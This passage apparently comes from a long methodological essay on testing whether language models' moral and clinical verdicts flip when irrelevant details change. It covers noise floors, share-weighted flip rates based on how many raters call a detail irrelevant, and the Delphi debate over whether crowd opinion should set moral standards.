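| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 8.3% | 2.8–5.5% |

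Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that flips after surface edits are largely within the noise. But their noise floor gives the model more chances to vary than their flip rate does, because it counts any disagreement among three runs, while a flip requires one particular run to differ from the reference. Suppose a model gives one verdict 95% of the time and another 5%. Its three runs will disagree 14% of the time, but a fourth run will differ from the majority of the first three only about 6% of the time.

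The last column gives an estimated noise floor for that fourth run. If a model wavers between two verdicts, this floor is between one third and two thirds of the researchers' figure. Surface edits then flip verdicts more often than noise does for every model except DeepSeek V3, though only by a few percentage points. Some of those flips may be reasonable, since one surface edit removed the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image, and many people would consider those details relevant.

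The change in point of view had a much larger effect than noise by any calculation. Telling the story in the third person flipped 27.3% of verdicts and the neutral first person 21.3%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that retelling a story can subtly change how responsible or how distant the people in it seem. They also adapted the instructions to each format, and models are sensitive to instructions. On 100 unaltered posts, 22.8% of verdicts changed when the models had to explain themselves before giving a verdict. (This sample contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, including the least stable kinds, so the figure is not directly comparable with those in the table.)

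The remarks meant to sway the reader flipped 10.8% of verdicts, sometimes in the opposite direction to the one intended. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, since caffeine made her anxious. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of asking whether he was in the wrong, three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him.

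Flips were concentrated in cases where the models were already unsure. Verdicts that no one was at fault flipped 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that the other person was at fault. The researchers also ran 200 posts 15 times each and measured how spread out the verdicts were, on a scale from 0 (always the same verdict) to 1 (evenly spread over all five). The correlation between this spread and the flip rate, which varied by model, is given as 0.23 to 0.49 in the paper's results section but 0.37 to 0.71 in its abstract. At a spread of 0.4, the researchers' statistical model predicted that 35% to 55% of verdicts would flip.

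Much of that concentration may be noise. A model that splits its answers about 65 to 35 between two verdicts has a spread of 0.4, and two of its runs on an unaltered post would differ 46% of the time, which is in the middle of the predicted range. At a spread of 0.05, the same calculation gives a noise floor of only about 3%, but the predicted flip rate was 15% to 25%. Relative to noise, the edits may have mattered more where the models seemed sure.

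### A clinical study with a retest baseline

For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), Chandak, Alkin and colleagues wrote 50 medical dilemmas in which either of two recommendations is defensible. In one, the parents of a very premature baby with severe bleeding in the brain want intensive treatment to continue, while several clinicians worry that it is disproportionate. Twenty-five American physicians gave their recommendations, and 12 models answered each case ten times.

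In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. But the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on 82% of cases, and models were no less consistent on the cases that divided physicians most. A tester therefore cannot estimate a model's noise floor from how much people disagree.

The researchers then reworded the phrases that carried the ethical conflict and ran three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) ten times on each version. They measured the share of runs that departed from the model's majority answer to the original. It was 3% when the wording stayed the same, less than 9% at every level of rewording, and 23% when they reversed the values, for example by having a patient prefer the other treatment. They subtract the 3% to get what they call the flip delta, which is less than 6 points for rewording and 20 points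 for reversed values.

This baseline is a better comparison for the flip rate than the one in the Reddit study, because Chandak and colleagues compare single runs with a majority answer in both cases. It is probably still slightly too low, because the repeated runs determined the majority answer and were therefore more likely to agree with it.

### What subtraction corrects and what it misses

Without subtraction, an erratic model looks sensitive to every detail a tester changes. Subtracting the noise floor removes that part of the average flip rate, but it doesn't identify which flips were noise, and the remainder is not the size of the detail's effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues derive what to expect when a model gives a verdict with probability *p*₁ on the original case and *p*₂ on the altered one:

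flip rate = average of the two noise floors + (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The formula squares the change in probability, so small effects are almost invisible in the flip rate. A detail that moves a probability by 10 percentage points adds only one point to the rate. The formula also requires a noise floor for both versions of the case, but many testers would repeat only the original. The table shows what happens if they repeat only that version.

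| Probability of "admit", original and altered | Floor, original | Floor, altered | Flip rate | Flip rate minus original's floor | Flip rate minus average floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 0 | 1 point |
| 0.60 and 0.80 | 48% | 32% | 44% | −4 points | 4 points |
| 0.05 and 0.25 | 9.5% | 37.5% | 27.5% | 18 points | 4 points |

The detail has the same 20-point effect in the last two rows, but subtracting only the original's noise floor makes it look negative in the first of them and large in the second. A flip rate no higher than the noise floor is therefore not evidence that the detail had no effect.

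The direction of the flips is often more informative than their number. If a benchmark produces 20 flips and all of them are due to noise, each is equally likely to go either way. A split of 16 to 4 or more extreme would then occur only about 1% of the time, so it is good evidence of an effect even if the noise floor predicts 20 or more flips. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend a test of this kind, but point out that it misses effects that cancel out because they go in opposite directions in different cases.

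Repeating an identical prompt also cannot show how the model responds to rewording unrelated to the detail being tested. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they kept the gender the same and paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. A tester who subtracted only the variation between identical prompts could have attributed these changes to gender, when they mostly reflected sensitivity to any edit.

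Yang and colleagues therefore compare each edit with a paraphrase that changes about as many words. When they reanalysed an earlier study of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests were still significant. The method can detect real effects, since they used it to find clear gender bias in how models guessed people's occupations from biographies. By this standard, the surface edits in the Reddit study are an imperfect baseline for the change in point of view, because they alter a sentence or less, while changing the point of view alters the whole post.

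The noise floor is also an estimate. In the example at the start, a model flipped on 12 of 200 pairs, or 6%, and had a noise floor of 5%. If the tester measured the floor on 200 repeated cases, the one-point difference has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so it could easily be chance.

A high noise floor is also a fault. Suppose two models both flip on 25% of pairs, but one has a noise floor of 20% and the other 5%. The first looks better after the noise floor is subtracted, but it gives different advice to patients with identical cases one time in five. A tester should report the noise floor next to the flip rate, and calculate both with the same weights if some pairs count for more than others. Subtracting the noise floor still doesn't show whether the remaining flips are mistakes, because that depends on whether the changed detail should count.

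## How flip rates change when relevance is a share of raters

When people disagree about whether a detail should count, a tester can include the irrelevance share *q* in the flip rate in two simple ways. One is to keep only the pairs where most raters call the detail irrelevant and count the model's flips on those. The other is to keep every pair but weight each flip by *q*, the share of raters who say the detail should not matter.

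Write *q*ᵢ for the irrelevance share of pair *i*, and let *f*ᵢ be 1 if the model flips on that pair and 0 if it doesn't. Then

majority flip rate = average of *f*ᵢ over the pairs with *q*ᵢ above 0.5

share-weighted flip rate = Σ *q*ᵢ*f*ᵢ / Σ *q*ᵢ

Dorner and colleagues used the majority flip rate to score toxicity classifiers, reporting one minus the rate as fairness. No published invariance test appears to use the share-weighted flip rate, although several published formulas are similar to it.

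### Two models that change places

The two rates can rank models in opposite orders. In an invented example, a triage benchmark has 60 pairs that change the colour of the patient's jacket, 30 that make the patient a caregiver and 10 that change the patient's age.

| | Pairs | Model A's flips | Model B's flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacket (*q* = 0.95) | 60 | 3 | 9 |
| Caregiver (*q* = 0.6) | 30 | 10 | 3 |
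| Age (*q* = 0.3) | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Majority flip rate | | 14.4% | 13.3% |
| Share-weighted flip rate | | 13.3% | 14.0% |

For Model A, the calculations are

majority: (3 + 10) / (60 + 30) = 14.4%

share-weighted: (0.95 × 3 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 5) / (0.95 × 60 + 0.6 × 30 + 0.3 × 10) = 10.35 / 78 = 13.3%

Each flip on a jacket or caregiver pair adds 1.1 percentage points to the majority rate. In the share-weighted rate, a jacket flip adds 1.2 points and a caregiver flip adds 0.8. This weighting favors Model A, whose flips are mostly on caregiver pairs, over Model B, whose flips are mostly on jacket pairs. But the share-weighted rate also counts the age pairs, which the majority rate excludes, and they narrow Model A's lead from 2.0 points to 0.8.

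These gaps are far too small to matter. With flip rates like these, a tester would need roughly a hundred times as many pairs to be confident of either ranking. A tester can also list the flip rate for each kind of pair instead of relying on a single average. Model A flips on 5% of jacket pairs, 33% of caregiver pairs and 50% of age pairs, while Model B flips on 15%, 10% and 20%. From these rates, a hospital can see that Model B is more erratic about jackets and that Model A is more responsive to caregiving and age.

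The published totals from the final evaluation by Dorner and colleagues are compatible with a share-weighted flip rate anywhere from about 12% to about 32%. An ordinary classifier flipped on about 70 of the 394 pairs (18%) that most of the five workers wanted treated alike. The share-weighted rate would be about 12% if all those flips fell on pairs with a three-to-two vote and the classifier never flipped on the 106 excluded pairs. It would be about 32% if they all fell on unanimous pairs and the classifier also flipped on all 106 excluded pairs, with two of five workers objecting each time.

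### An average of the raters' own flip rates

If every rater judges every pair, the share-weighted rate is an average of the flip rates that the individual raters would calculate. Suppose rater *r* calls *n*ᵣ pairs irrelevant and the model flips on *k*ᵣ of them. That rater's flip rate is *k*ᵣ/*n*ᵣ. Averaging over the raters, with each weighted by *n*ᵣ, gives

Σ *n*ᵣ(*k*ᵣ/*n*ᵣ) / Σ *n*ᵣ = Σ *k*ᵣ / Σ *n*ᵣ

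The numerator of the last fraction counts each flip once for every rater who objects to it, so it equals the number of raters times Σ *q*ᵢ*f*ᵢ. The denominator equals the number of raters times Σ *q*ᵢ. The number of raters cancels, leaving the share-weighted flip rate.

The share-weighted flip rate can hide large differences between raters. On the earlier benchmark of age, dependants and jacket pairs, half of Panel A calculated a flip rate of 14% and the other half 2%, while everyone in Panel B calculated 11%. The share-weighted rate is 11% for both panels because they have the same shares.

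Panel A's simple average would be 8%. The share-weighted rate is higher because the strict raters apply their standard to three times as many pairs and so have three times the weight. A tester who wants every objection to count equally should use the share-weighted rate, and one who wants every rater to count equally should use the simple average. (The simple average has to leave out anyone who calls nothing irrelevant, because that person has no flip rate.)

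The majority flip rate is less stable than the share-weighted rate on this benchmark. Panel A splits evenly on age and dependants, so only the jacket pairs have a *q* above 0.5, and the majority rate is 2%. If one more rater decided that age must not count, the majority rate would rise to 11%, while the share-weighted rate would rise only from 11% to 11.4%.

### Small panels and other cutoffs

Because of this sensitivity, the majority ranking can depend on how many people the tester asks. The example with Models A and B assumed that the tester knew each *q* exactly. If five random raters judged each pair instead, about 32% of the caregiver pairs would drop out of the majority rate by chance, and about 16% of the age pairs would enter it. The majority rates would then average about 13.0% for Model A and 13.9% for Model B, so the majority rule would usually reverse its ranking of the two models.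 The share-weighted rates would still average about 13.3% and 14.0%, because a small panel's share is correct on average, though often wrong for a particular pair.

A cutoff can also remove a whole category from the test. *Evaluating Classification Systems Against Soft Labels with Fuzzy Precision and Recall* describes a sound recognition challenge whose organisers supplied soft labels but scored systems with a cutoff of 0.5. Six of the 17 kinds of sound dropped out of the evaluation because too few audio segments reached the cutoff. A majority rule would remove the age pairs from the invariance test in the same way.

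The cutoff doesn't have to be one half. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) treats a pair as a fairness violation when a chosen fraction of a panel of auditors objects to how a classifier treats the two people. The tester can vary that fraction without asking the auditors anything new. Applied to Models A and B, this gives:

| Share of raters who must object | Pairs counted | Model A | Model B |
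|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| More than 50% | 90 | 14.4% | 13.3% |
| 20% | 100 | 18.0% | 14.0% |

Model A is much better with a strict cutoff and worse with the other two cutoffs. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call the choice of a similar cutoff a policy determination.

The share-weighted rate doesn't require the tester to choose a cutoff. It equals the average of the flip rates at every cutoff between 0 and 1, with each rate weighted by the number of pairs that cutoff keeps. A caregiver pair with a *q* of 0.6 passes 60% of the cutoffs, so it gets a weight of 0.6.

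Cutoffs also give one auditor the deciding vote. Suppose five auditors will tolerate gaps of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40 percentage points between two patients' chances of treatment. Under majority rule, the panel reports a violation whenever the gap exceeds 10 points, just as the third auditor would alone. If four of the five have to object, the panel always agrees with the fourth auditor. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024) proves that one auditor decides under any rule where an extra objection can never cancel a violation. The deciding auditor may differ from pair to pair, but for a given pair is the same whatever the classifier does.

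### Published formulas that use shares

The closest precedent for weighting by shares comes from Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*. They ask stakeholders whether a fair classifier must treat two people the same, must treat the first at least as well as the second, must treat the second at least as well as the first, or may treat them differently. Each pair then contributes

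*w* × max(0, gap − tolerance)

where *w* is the share of stakeholders who want one person treated at least as well as the other, and the gap is how much lower that person's probability of a good outcome is. Jung and colleagues average these amounts over all the pairs, taking each in both directions.

They illustrate this with tennis umpires. Half of the stakeholders think that Serena Williams should be treated at least as well as James Blake, and 70% think that she should be treated at least as well as John McEnroe. She gets a good outcome 50% of the time, Blake 80% and McEnroe 90%. Three players make six ordered pairs, so with no tolerance the average is

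(0.5 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4) / 6 = 0.072

Unlike the share-weighted flip rate, this formula uses gaps in probability instead of flips and divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the shares. Changing only the divisor would not affect how models rank on a single benchmark, with Model A scoring 10.35% and Model B 10.95%. But it would make scores from different benchmarks hard to compare, because adding 100 pairs that nobody objects to would halve both scores even if the models behaved the same.

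Jung and colleagues use the formula to limit unfairness while training a classifier. They collected judgments from 43 people about defendants in the COMPAS data, but applied the method to one person's judgments at a time. Their experiments show that the method can enforce an individual's constraints, but not how it works when stakeholders disagree.

Unlike *q*, their weights depend on the direction of the flip. In the British ventilator survey, *q* was only 0.21 for a low chance of survival. But 49% of participants would presumably object if a model withdrew the ventilator because the patient's chances fell, and 72% if it gave the patient the ventilator for that reason. Where raters disagree about direction, it is better to weight each flip by the share who object to that change.

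The formula for the share-weighted flip rate already exists in the work on fuzzy precision and recall. Fuzzy recall adds up the overlap between a system's predictions and the soft labels, then divides by the sum of the soft labels. Treating each flip as a prediction and *q* as the soft label gives exactly Σ *q*ᵢ*f*ᵢ / Σ *q*ᵢ, although recall should normally be high and a flip rate should be low.

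The matching precision divides Σ *q*ᵢ*f*ᵢ by the number of flips, which gives the average share of raters who object to a flip. This is 0.58 for Model A and 0.78 for Model B. Model B flips less often than Model A (14 times against 18), but on average a larger share of raters objects to each flip.

### The behaviour that each score rewards

Developers who select or train models on a score will tend to get the behaviour that scores best. The table shows this behaviour for each kind of pair under five possible scores.

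| Score | Jacket (*q* = 0.95) | Caregiver (*q* = 0.6) | Age (*q* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority flip rate | Never flip | Never flip | Anything |
| Share-weighted flip rate | Never flip | Never flip | Never flip |
| Penalty of *q* for a flip, 1 − *q* for no flip | Never flip | Never flip | Always flip |
| Squared error on how often the model flips | Flip 5% of the time | Flip 40% of the time | Flip 70% of the time |
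| Squared error on the model's prediction of *q* | Anything | Anything | Anything |

A model that recommends Person A in every case scores zero on either flip rate, even if it uses no information about the patients. A low flip rate is therefore meaningful only with evidence that the model changes its recommendation when it should.

One might try to supply that evidence within the same score by also penalising the model when it doesn't flip:

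penalty = *q*ᵢ*f*ᵢ + (1 − *q*ᵢ)(1 − *f*ᵢ)

This scoring still favours following the majority, even though it looks fair to both sides. On a caregiver pair, the penalty is 0.6 for flipping and 0.4 for not flipping, so it is always better not to flip. Flipping some of the time doesn't help, because the average penalty is then between 0.4 and 0.6. The shares affect only how much a model adds to its penalty by departing from the majority. In the example with Models A and B, a model that followed the majority on every pair would have an average penalty of 0.18, compared with 0.25 for Model A and 0.30 for Model B.

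Another idea is to run the model many times on each pair and compare how often it flips with the share of raters who would not object:

penalty = (flip frequency − (1 − *q*))²

Squared error is a standard score for forecasts because, on average, forecasters do best by giving the probability they believe. When it is used to score behaviour, the best-scoring model flips 40% of the time, because 40% of raters would let caregiving count. No rater asked for this, since six in ten want no flips and the other four presumably want caregiving to decide the cases where it is important enough, not a random 40% of them.

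Suppose the model ignores caregiving and picks Person A at random 72% of the time in both versions. Its verdicts will differ about 40% of the time (2 × 0.72 × 0.28), which gives it an almost perfect score.

Asking the model to predict *q* avoids both problems, because the model gains nothing by siding with the majority or acting at random. If the tester asks what share of people would say that caregiving must not count, and scores the answer by squared error, the best answer is 0.6. Small panels don't bias the comparison between models, because sampling error in the observed share adds the same amount, on average, to every model's penalty.

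But predicting the shares tests what a model knows about public opinion. A model could predict every share perfectly and still flip its verdict on every jacket pair. The experiments by Libert and colleagues give a reason to take this possibility seriously, because rewording changed the decisions of models that had listed much the same moral features with and without added noise. Good predictions may help a model that has to tell a doctor that people disagree about caregiving, but they don't replace a test of the model's verdicts.

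### When a relevant detail leaves the verdict unchanged

A more basic fault in penalising non-flips is that a relevant detail doesn't always change the verdict, even when every rater agrees it is relevant. One participant in the kidney interviews, for example, considered dependants only when the expected gains were close. A model that reasons the same way won't flip when the gains are far apart, and penalising it for that would push it to overreact.

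A non-flip is an error only if the verdict should change, so it would not be an error merely because every rater said that caregiving *must* matter. The verdict might need to change if Person A's chance of success fell from 85% to 20%. For pairs like that, the tester can ask raters for their verdicts on both versions and mark the model's verdicts against them. This is an ordinary test with an answer key, and the tester should not average its results with the flip rate.

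Recent practice allows for details that may affect the response but don't have to. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender and gave each pair one of three labels. A pair is *invariant* if both prompts should get the same response, *dependent* if the response requires the demographic information, and *agnostic* if either kind of response is acceptable. They scored the agnostic pairs by both the invariant and dependent standards. Each dependent label also had to include the specific content that should differ between the two responses, so other differences are not enough.

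Demir and colleagues call these labels contestable normative claims. They plan to release the prompts but not their scoring rubrics or the division into test sets, because they don't want to present their own view of what is irrelevant as ground truth. This is understandable, but it makes the results harder to check. Publishing irrelevance shares for each pair would let other researchers see which labels are disputed. An agnostic label alone doesn't show whether everyone accepts both kinds of response or half of the raters reject one.

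When more than one response is acceptable, a model can flip between two acceptable verdicts or from an acceptable verdict to a bad one. Bellibatlu and colleagues define a version of the flip rate that counts a flip only if both actions fall within a range that clinicians have approved, so clinical mistakes don't inflate the measure of how sensitive the model is to a patient's group. They have no results for it yet because the clinical review that would set those ranges is unfinished.

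### Flips and shifts in probability

All the flip rates so far treat the model's verdict as a yes-or-no matter. If the model gives different answers on different runs, a tester can instead measure how far the detail moves its probabilities. The two measures can disagree sharply:

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "admit", original | 52% | 95% |
| Probability of "admit", altered | 48% | 55% |
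| Does the most likely verdict change? | Yes | No |
| Shift in probability | 4 points | 40 points |
| Chance that one run of each version gives different verdicts | 50% | 45.5% |

The detail barely changes the verdict probabilities in the first pair, but it changes which verdict is most likely. In the second pair, it makes a refusal nine times as likely, yet the most likely verdict stays the same. Comparing single runs is not much better than comparing the most likely verdicts, since the two pairs flip about equally often. The first pair's noise floor is 50%, nearly the same as its flip rate, so nearly all of its flips are noise. The second pair's noise floor averages 29.5%.

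To use shifts with shares, the tester can replace each flip with the size of the shift, *d*ᵢ:

share-weighted shift = Σ *q*ᵢ*d*ᵢ / Σ *q*ᵢ

This is close to Jung and colleagues' formula with zero tolerance, but the divisor is different. With a tolerance of 5 points, the first pair would add nothing and the second would add 35 of its 40 points. If there are more than two verdicts, *d*ᵢ can be replaced with a distance between distributions, such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* lists as a soft measure.

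The more useful measure depends on how people will use the model. If a hospital sets the temperature to zero, a shift from 52/48 to 48/52 changes whether a patient is admitted. If the hospital uses sampled answers, the altered detail harms patients in the second pair far more, because it raises their chance of refusal from 5% to 45%.

Shifts take more runs to measure, and small samples exaggerate them. If a model admits a patient exactly half the time and the altered detail has no effect, the admission rates from ten runs of each version will still differ by about 18 percentage points on average. The tester therefore needs to compare the measured shift with the shift between two sets of runs of the same version. Averaging signed shifts over many pairs would avoid the exaggeration, but shifts in opposite directions would cancel.

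The shift also has to be measured pair by pair. If a model admits 50 of 100 patients in each version, its overall admission rate is the same, even if it admits an entirely different 50. Bellibatlu and colleagues make this point about an earlier study that reran 100 medical cases five times and found no significant difference between the repetitions, because individual recommendations could still have changed often.

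Measuring flips or shifts in verdicts misses changes in the rest of the answer. Demir and colleagues trained a small model to make similar word-by-word predictions for both prompts in a pair. The model did well on tests with fixed answer choices but much worse when it wrote freely, because it inserted short remarks about the person's race or gender into otherwise similar responses. The researchers therefore had other language models rate whether the advice, the tone and the assumptions about the person's abilities stayed the same. A tester could weight those ratings by *q* too, but would first have to ask raters whether it is acceptable for the detail to affect the tone as well as the verdict.

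### The share of people who accept every feature

Some of the researchers behind the bail surveys proposed a score that keeps each person's judgments together. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, define a classifier's *process fairness* as

(people who consider every feature it uses fair) / (all the people asked)

They also define two versions that take a feature's effects into account, because people may change their minds when they learn that a feature makes predictions more accurate or makes outcomes less equal between groups. An earlier workshop paper by Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2016), *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, gives exact figures. They asked 100 American MTurk workers about nine features that could help predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Four of them were:

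| Feature | Fair to use | Fair if it improves accuracy | Fair if it makes black people more likely than white people to be rated high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | 95% | 93% | 83% |
| Age | 44% | 61% | 32% |
| Gender | 26% | 55% | 24% |
| Race | 21% | 42% | 17% |

The researchers then trained a classifier on each of the 512 possible combinations of features. The most accurate was right 68.1% of the time but had a process fairness of only 0.12. A classifier that used only the number of prior offences was right 63.0% of the time and had a process fairness of 0.95. Using no features gave a perfect process fairness of 1 and an accuracy of 55.6%.

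Process fairness requires each person's answers because it can't be calculated from the percentages for separate features. If 44% of people accept age and 26% accept gender, the share who accept both could be anything from 0 to 26%. Because it uses individual answers, process fairness can distinguish between Panels A and B, which the share-weighted flip rate can't do. If a classifier uses age and dependants, half of Panel A accepts both features and nobody in Panel B does.

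The score gives a developer whose model already uses one widely rejected feature little reason to avoid a second. Adding gender to a classifier that uses only prior offences lowers its process fairness from 0.95 to at most 0.26. But if the classifier already uses race, its score is at most 0.21, so adding gender can't lower it by more than that. The 2018 paper proves that, in general, adding an unpopular feature never lowers the score more, and may lower it less, when the classifier already uses other features.

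Process fairness also assumes that someone knows which features the model uses. This is easy to know for a classifier with nine inputs, but a language model takes the whole case as input, so the tester has to infer from its behaviour which details affected the verdict. Requiring a perfect record would be too strict, because a single random flip on a jacket pair would reduce the score to zero.

A workable adaptation is to set a limit on the flip rate and report the share of raters by whose own standards the model stays within it. No published study appears to have tried this. With a limit of 5%, the triage model in the earlier example would score 0.5 with Panel A and 0 with Panel B. Like the scores based on *q*, this score counts a prejudiced rater's acceptance the same as anyone else's.

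## Whether the share of raters should decide what a model may respond to

Any score that uses the irrelevance share lets the raters' prejudices into the weights. Suppose 30% of raters say that a patient's race may affect who gets treated. Then *q* is 0.7, and the share-weighted rate counts each flip on race as 0.7 of a flip. Take a benchmark with 100 pairs that change race and 100 that change jacket colour, which every rater calls irrelevant. A model that flips on 20 jacket pairs and no race pairs scores 20/170, or 11.8%. A model that flips on 20 race pairs and no jacket pairs scores 14/170, or 8.2%, so the model that discriminates by race gets the lower, better score.

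The underlying objection is that the distribution of opinion does not settle what is right or lawful. A court deciding whether a hospital discriminated applies the law, however many people disagree with it. The law occasionally gives opinion authority, as when American obscenity law has jurors apply the standards of their community, but nobody has given that authority to crowd workers who rate test pairs.

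A figure of 30% is plausible, given that 21% of people in the 2016 survey by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues accepted race as a predictor of reoffending, and 42% did if it improved accuracy. But some people who want race to count want it to help disadvantaged groups, as most of them apparently did in the British ventilator survey. Suppose 30 of every 100 raters would let race count, and 25 of those 30 want it to help disadvantaged groups. Then 95 of the 100 object to a flip against a disadvantaged patient, and weighting flips by direction raises that flip's weight from 0.7 to 0.95. This restores most of the penalty for discrimination, though the other five raters still reduce it slightly.

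### Majority votes and hard cases

People who favour shares can reply that a majority vote has the same flaw and makes it harder to see. If 30% of raters would let race matter, the vote protects patients better than the share does. If 55% would, race flips don't count at all under the vote, while the share-weighted rate still counts each one at 0.45. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, point out that most people in some parts of Europe hold anti-Roma views. A benchmark built there by majority vote might label Roma ethnicity "relevant", and its users would not learn of the disagreement even if 45% of raters had objected.

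Another reply is that the distribution of raters' answers can show that a case is difficult without setting the standard for it. Kilov and colleagues call comparisons with human answers "sometimes metaethically dubious", but they also consider people mostly competent moral reasoners, particularly in clear cases. If they are right, a 60/40 split over whether a patient's dependants are relevant is some evidence that the case is not clear, and a tester can examine the model's flips on it more closely instead of discounting them. But a split may also come from some raters' poor moral judgment. If 30% would let race count against a patient, that is hardly evidence that racial discrimination is a difficult moral question. The tester needs the raters' reasons to tell these situations apart.

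A third defence is that researchers can score how faithfully a model reflects public views without endorsing those views. Much of the field measures something like this. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments. The best-known dispute about whether such work can stay neutral is over a model called Delphi.

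### The dispute over Delphi

Delphi, released in 2021, gives a moral verdict on a short description of an action. It labels ignoring a friend's phone call as rude, but as okay if the friends have just had a fight. Its training data contained about 1.7 million examples derived from crowd workers' judgments.

Delphi's makers described it as a model of *descriptive* ethics, the study of what people believe about morality. Talat and colleagues reply that a model that produces moral verdicts is *normative* whatever its makers intend, because a verdict ranks actions as better or worse. They also reject the analogy with a famous contest in which the average of people's guesses came very close to the weight of an ox. Somebody could check the ox's weight, and they consider it a category error to treat morality as the same kind of question.

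They add that moral views change because people dissent from accepted ones, as the abolition of slavery shows. A model trained on existing judgments follows majority opinion but gives nobody a chance to argue back, which they call "populism without democracy". No one is clearly accountable for its verdicts either, since the crowd workers neither control the model nor know what it outputs. An invariance test would have the same problem. If 80% of raters in some earlier decade had said that an applicant's sex may matter in hiring, a share-weighted score would have counted each decision that flipped with the applicant's sex as a fifth of an error.

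The Delphi researchers used a revised version of *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) to answer the first version of the critique, which Talat, Blix and colleagues published in 2021 as *A Word on Machine Ethics*. They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views in many countries since 1981 without telling anyone to adopt them. Moving from "most people think this" to "everyone should abide by this" takes a further argument, which they say they do not make. They also do not endorse using Delphi to make decisions.

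The comparison works for a model that reports what share of people hold a view. It works less well for one that just answers "It's wrong", and even less well for a score that developers use to choose between models. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* lists the majority-vote answers in its test set among its "prescriptive top-down constraints". By the same reasoning, using *q* to decide how much a flip counts is prescriptive, even though publishing *q* only describes what raters think.

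The two sides also disagree about whether conflicting judgments can support a moral standard. Talat and colleagues argue that a framework built from them would contradict itself. The Delphi researchers reply that only the finished principles have to be consistent, and that moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions. That is a fair answer, but somebody still has to resolve the conflicts, and averaging does not resolve them. As List and Pettit's work on courts showed, majority labels can contradict each other even when each rater is consistent.

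The Delphi researchers take no side on whether objective moral truth exists. They say that someone who believes in it could see averaging people's judgments as a way to approach it, just as the average of many guesses at the number of marbles in a jar comes close to the right number. Someone who thinks that people construct morality could treat the judgments as raw material for it. But the marbles analogy requires errors that mostly cancel out, and a prejudice that many raters share does not cancel out.

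Both sides accept that opinion needs an outside check. The Delphi researchers cite the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a moral theory must "work from both ends", and they used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as their check. They combined 38 rights with 213 kinds of people to make about 8,000 statements, such as that poor people have the right to own property. They counted every statement Delphi disagreed with as evidence of bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall and 6.1% of those about socio-economic groups. The overall rate fell to 0.2% when the statements said that people *should* have the right. Further training on about 200,000 crowdsourced answers, many of them about race, gender and other identities, cut the overall rate for the original statements from 1.3% to 0.7%.

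This was in effect an invariance test that used a document instead of a panel to establish that the changed detail was irrelevant. The researchers acknowledge that the Declaration excludes some people's opinions, including those of anyone who supports slavery, but they consider some exclusion unavoidable.

### Whose judgments count

If excluding some opinions is unavoidable, a tester has to say which ones and why. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, which Talat co-wrote, criticizes perspectivists for often leaving this unsaid. It calls on researchers to state whether a question has a correct answer, whose perspectives that answer rests on, and whether some perspectives count for more than others. Possible practices range from "democratic" to "expert-driven". Researchers can't reasonably ask people without medical training to label medical data, but all members of a community should have a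 say in its norms. A triage benchmark needs both approaches, because doctors should judge whether a patient's kidney function affects survival, but the community should have a say in whether parents deserve priority.

*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* also distinguishes statistical bias from prejudice, which researchers often confuse. A rater whose answers are far from the average is statistically biased. But if the only Roma rater on a panel is also the only one who says that ethnicity must not count, the average answer may reflect prejudice. Giving less weight to unusual raters could then make the score worse. A model's decisions also affect some people more than others, so giving every rater equal weight is a moral choice too.

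Valette (2024), in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, argues that perspectivism mistakes sincerity for truth. A rater's honest answer is a fact about that rater and may be poor evidence about the text, especially if the rater is tired, worried or hungry. Valette also objects that perspectivism makes discrimination visible, measurable and computable instead of fighting it.

Valette's charge about truth is somewhat overstated, since he grants that perspectivists offer several interpretations and not alternative scientific truths. His complaint about discrimination is unfair to someone who only publishes the shares, because people can't easily fight a prejudice they don't know about. But it fits the share-weighted flip rate, which reduces a model's penalty for responding to race because 30% of raters would let race matter.

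Valette sees the main ethical problem in annotation work itself, which is repetitive, solitary and badly paid. Keeping every rater's answer does not change that. Some variation may come from the working conditions, in which case a soft label partly reflects fatigue. He would replace much of this labour with slower, more skilled analysis of whole texts. For relevance judgments, that might mean paying a small panel to study each case and explain its answers. The reasons would be better, but so few raters would give a poor estimate of *q*, and somebody would still have to decide whose reasons prevail.

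### Three kinds of pluralism and a single verdict

The Delphi dispute assumes that a model must have one moral outlook. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways in which a model could accommodate several:

- An *Overton* pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable.)
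- A *steerable* model faithfully adopts a viewpoint that somebody specifies.
- A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

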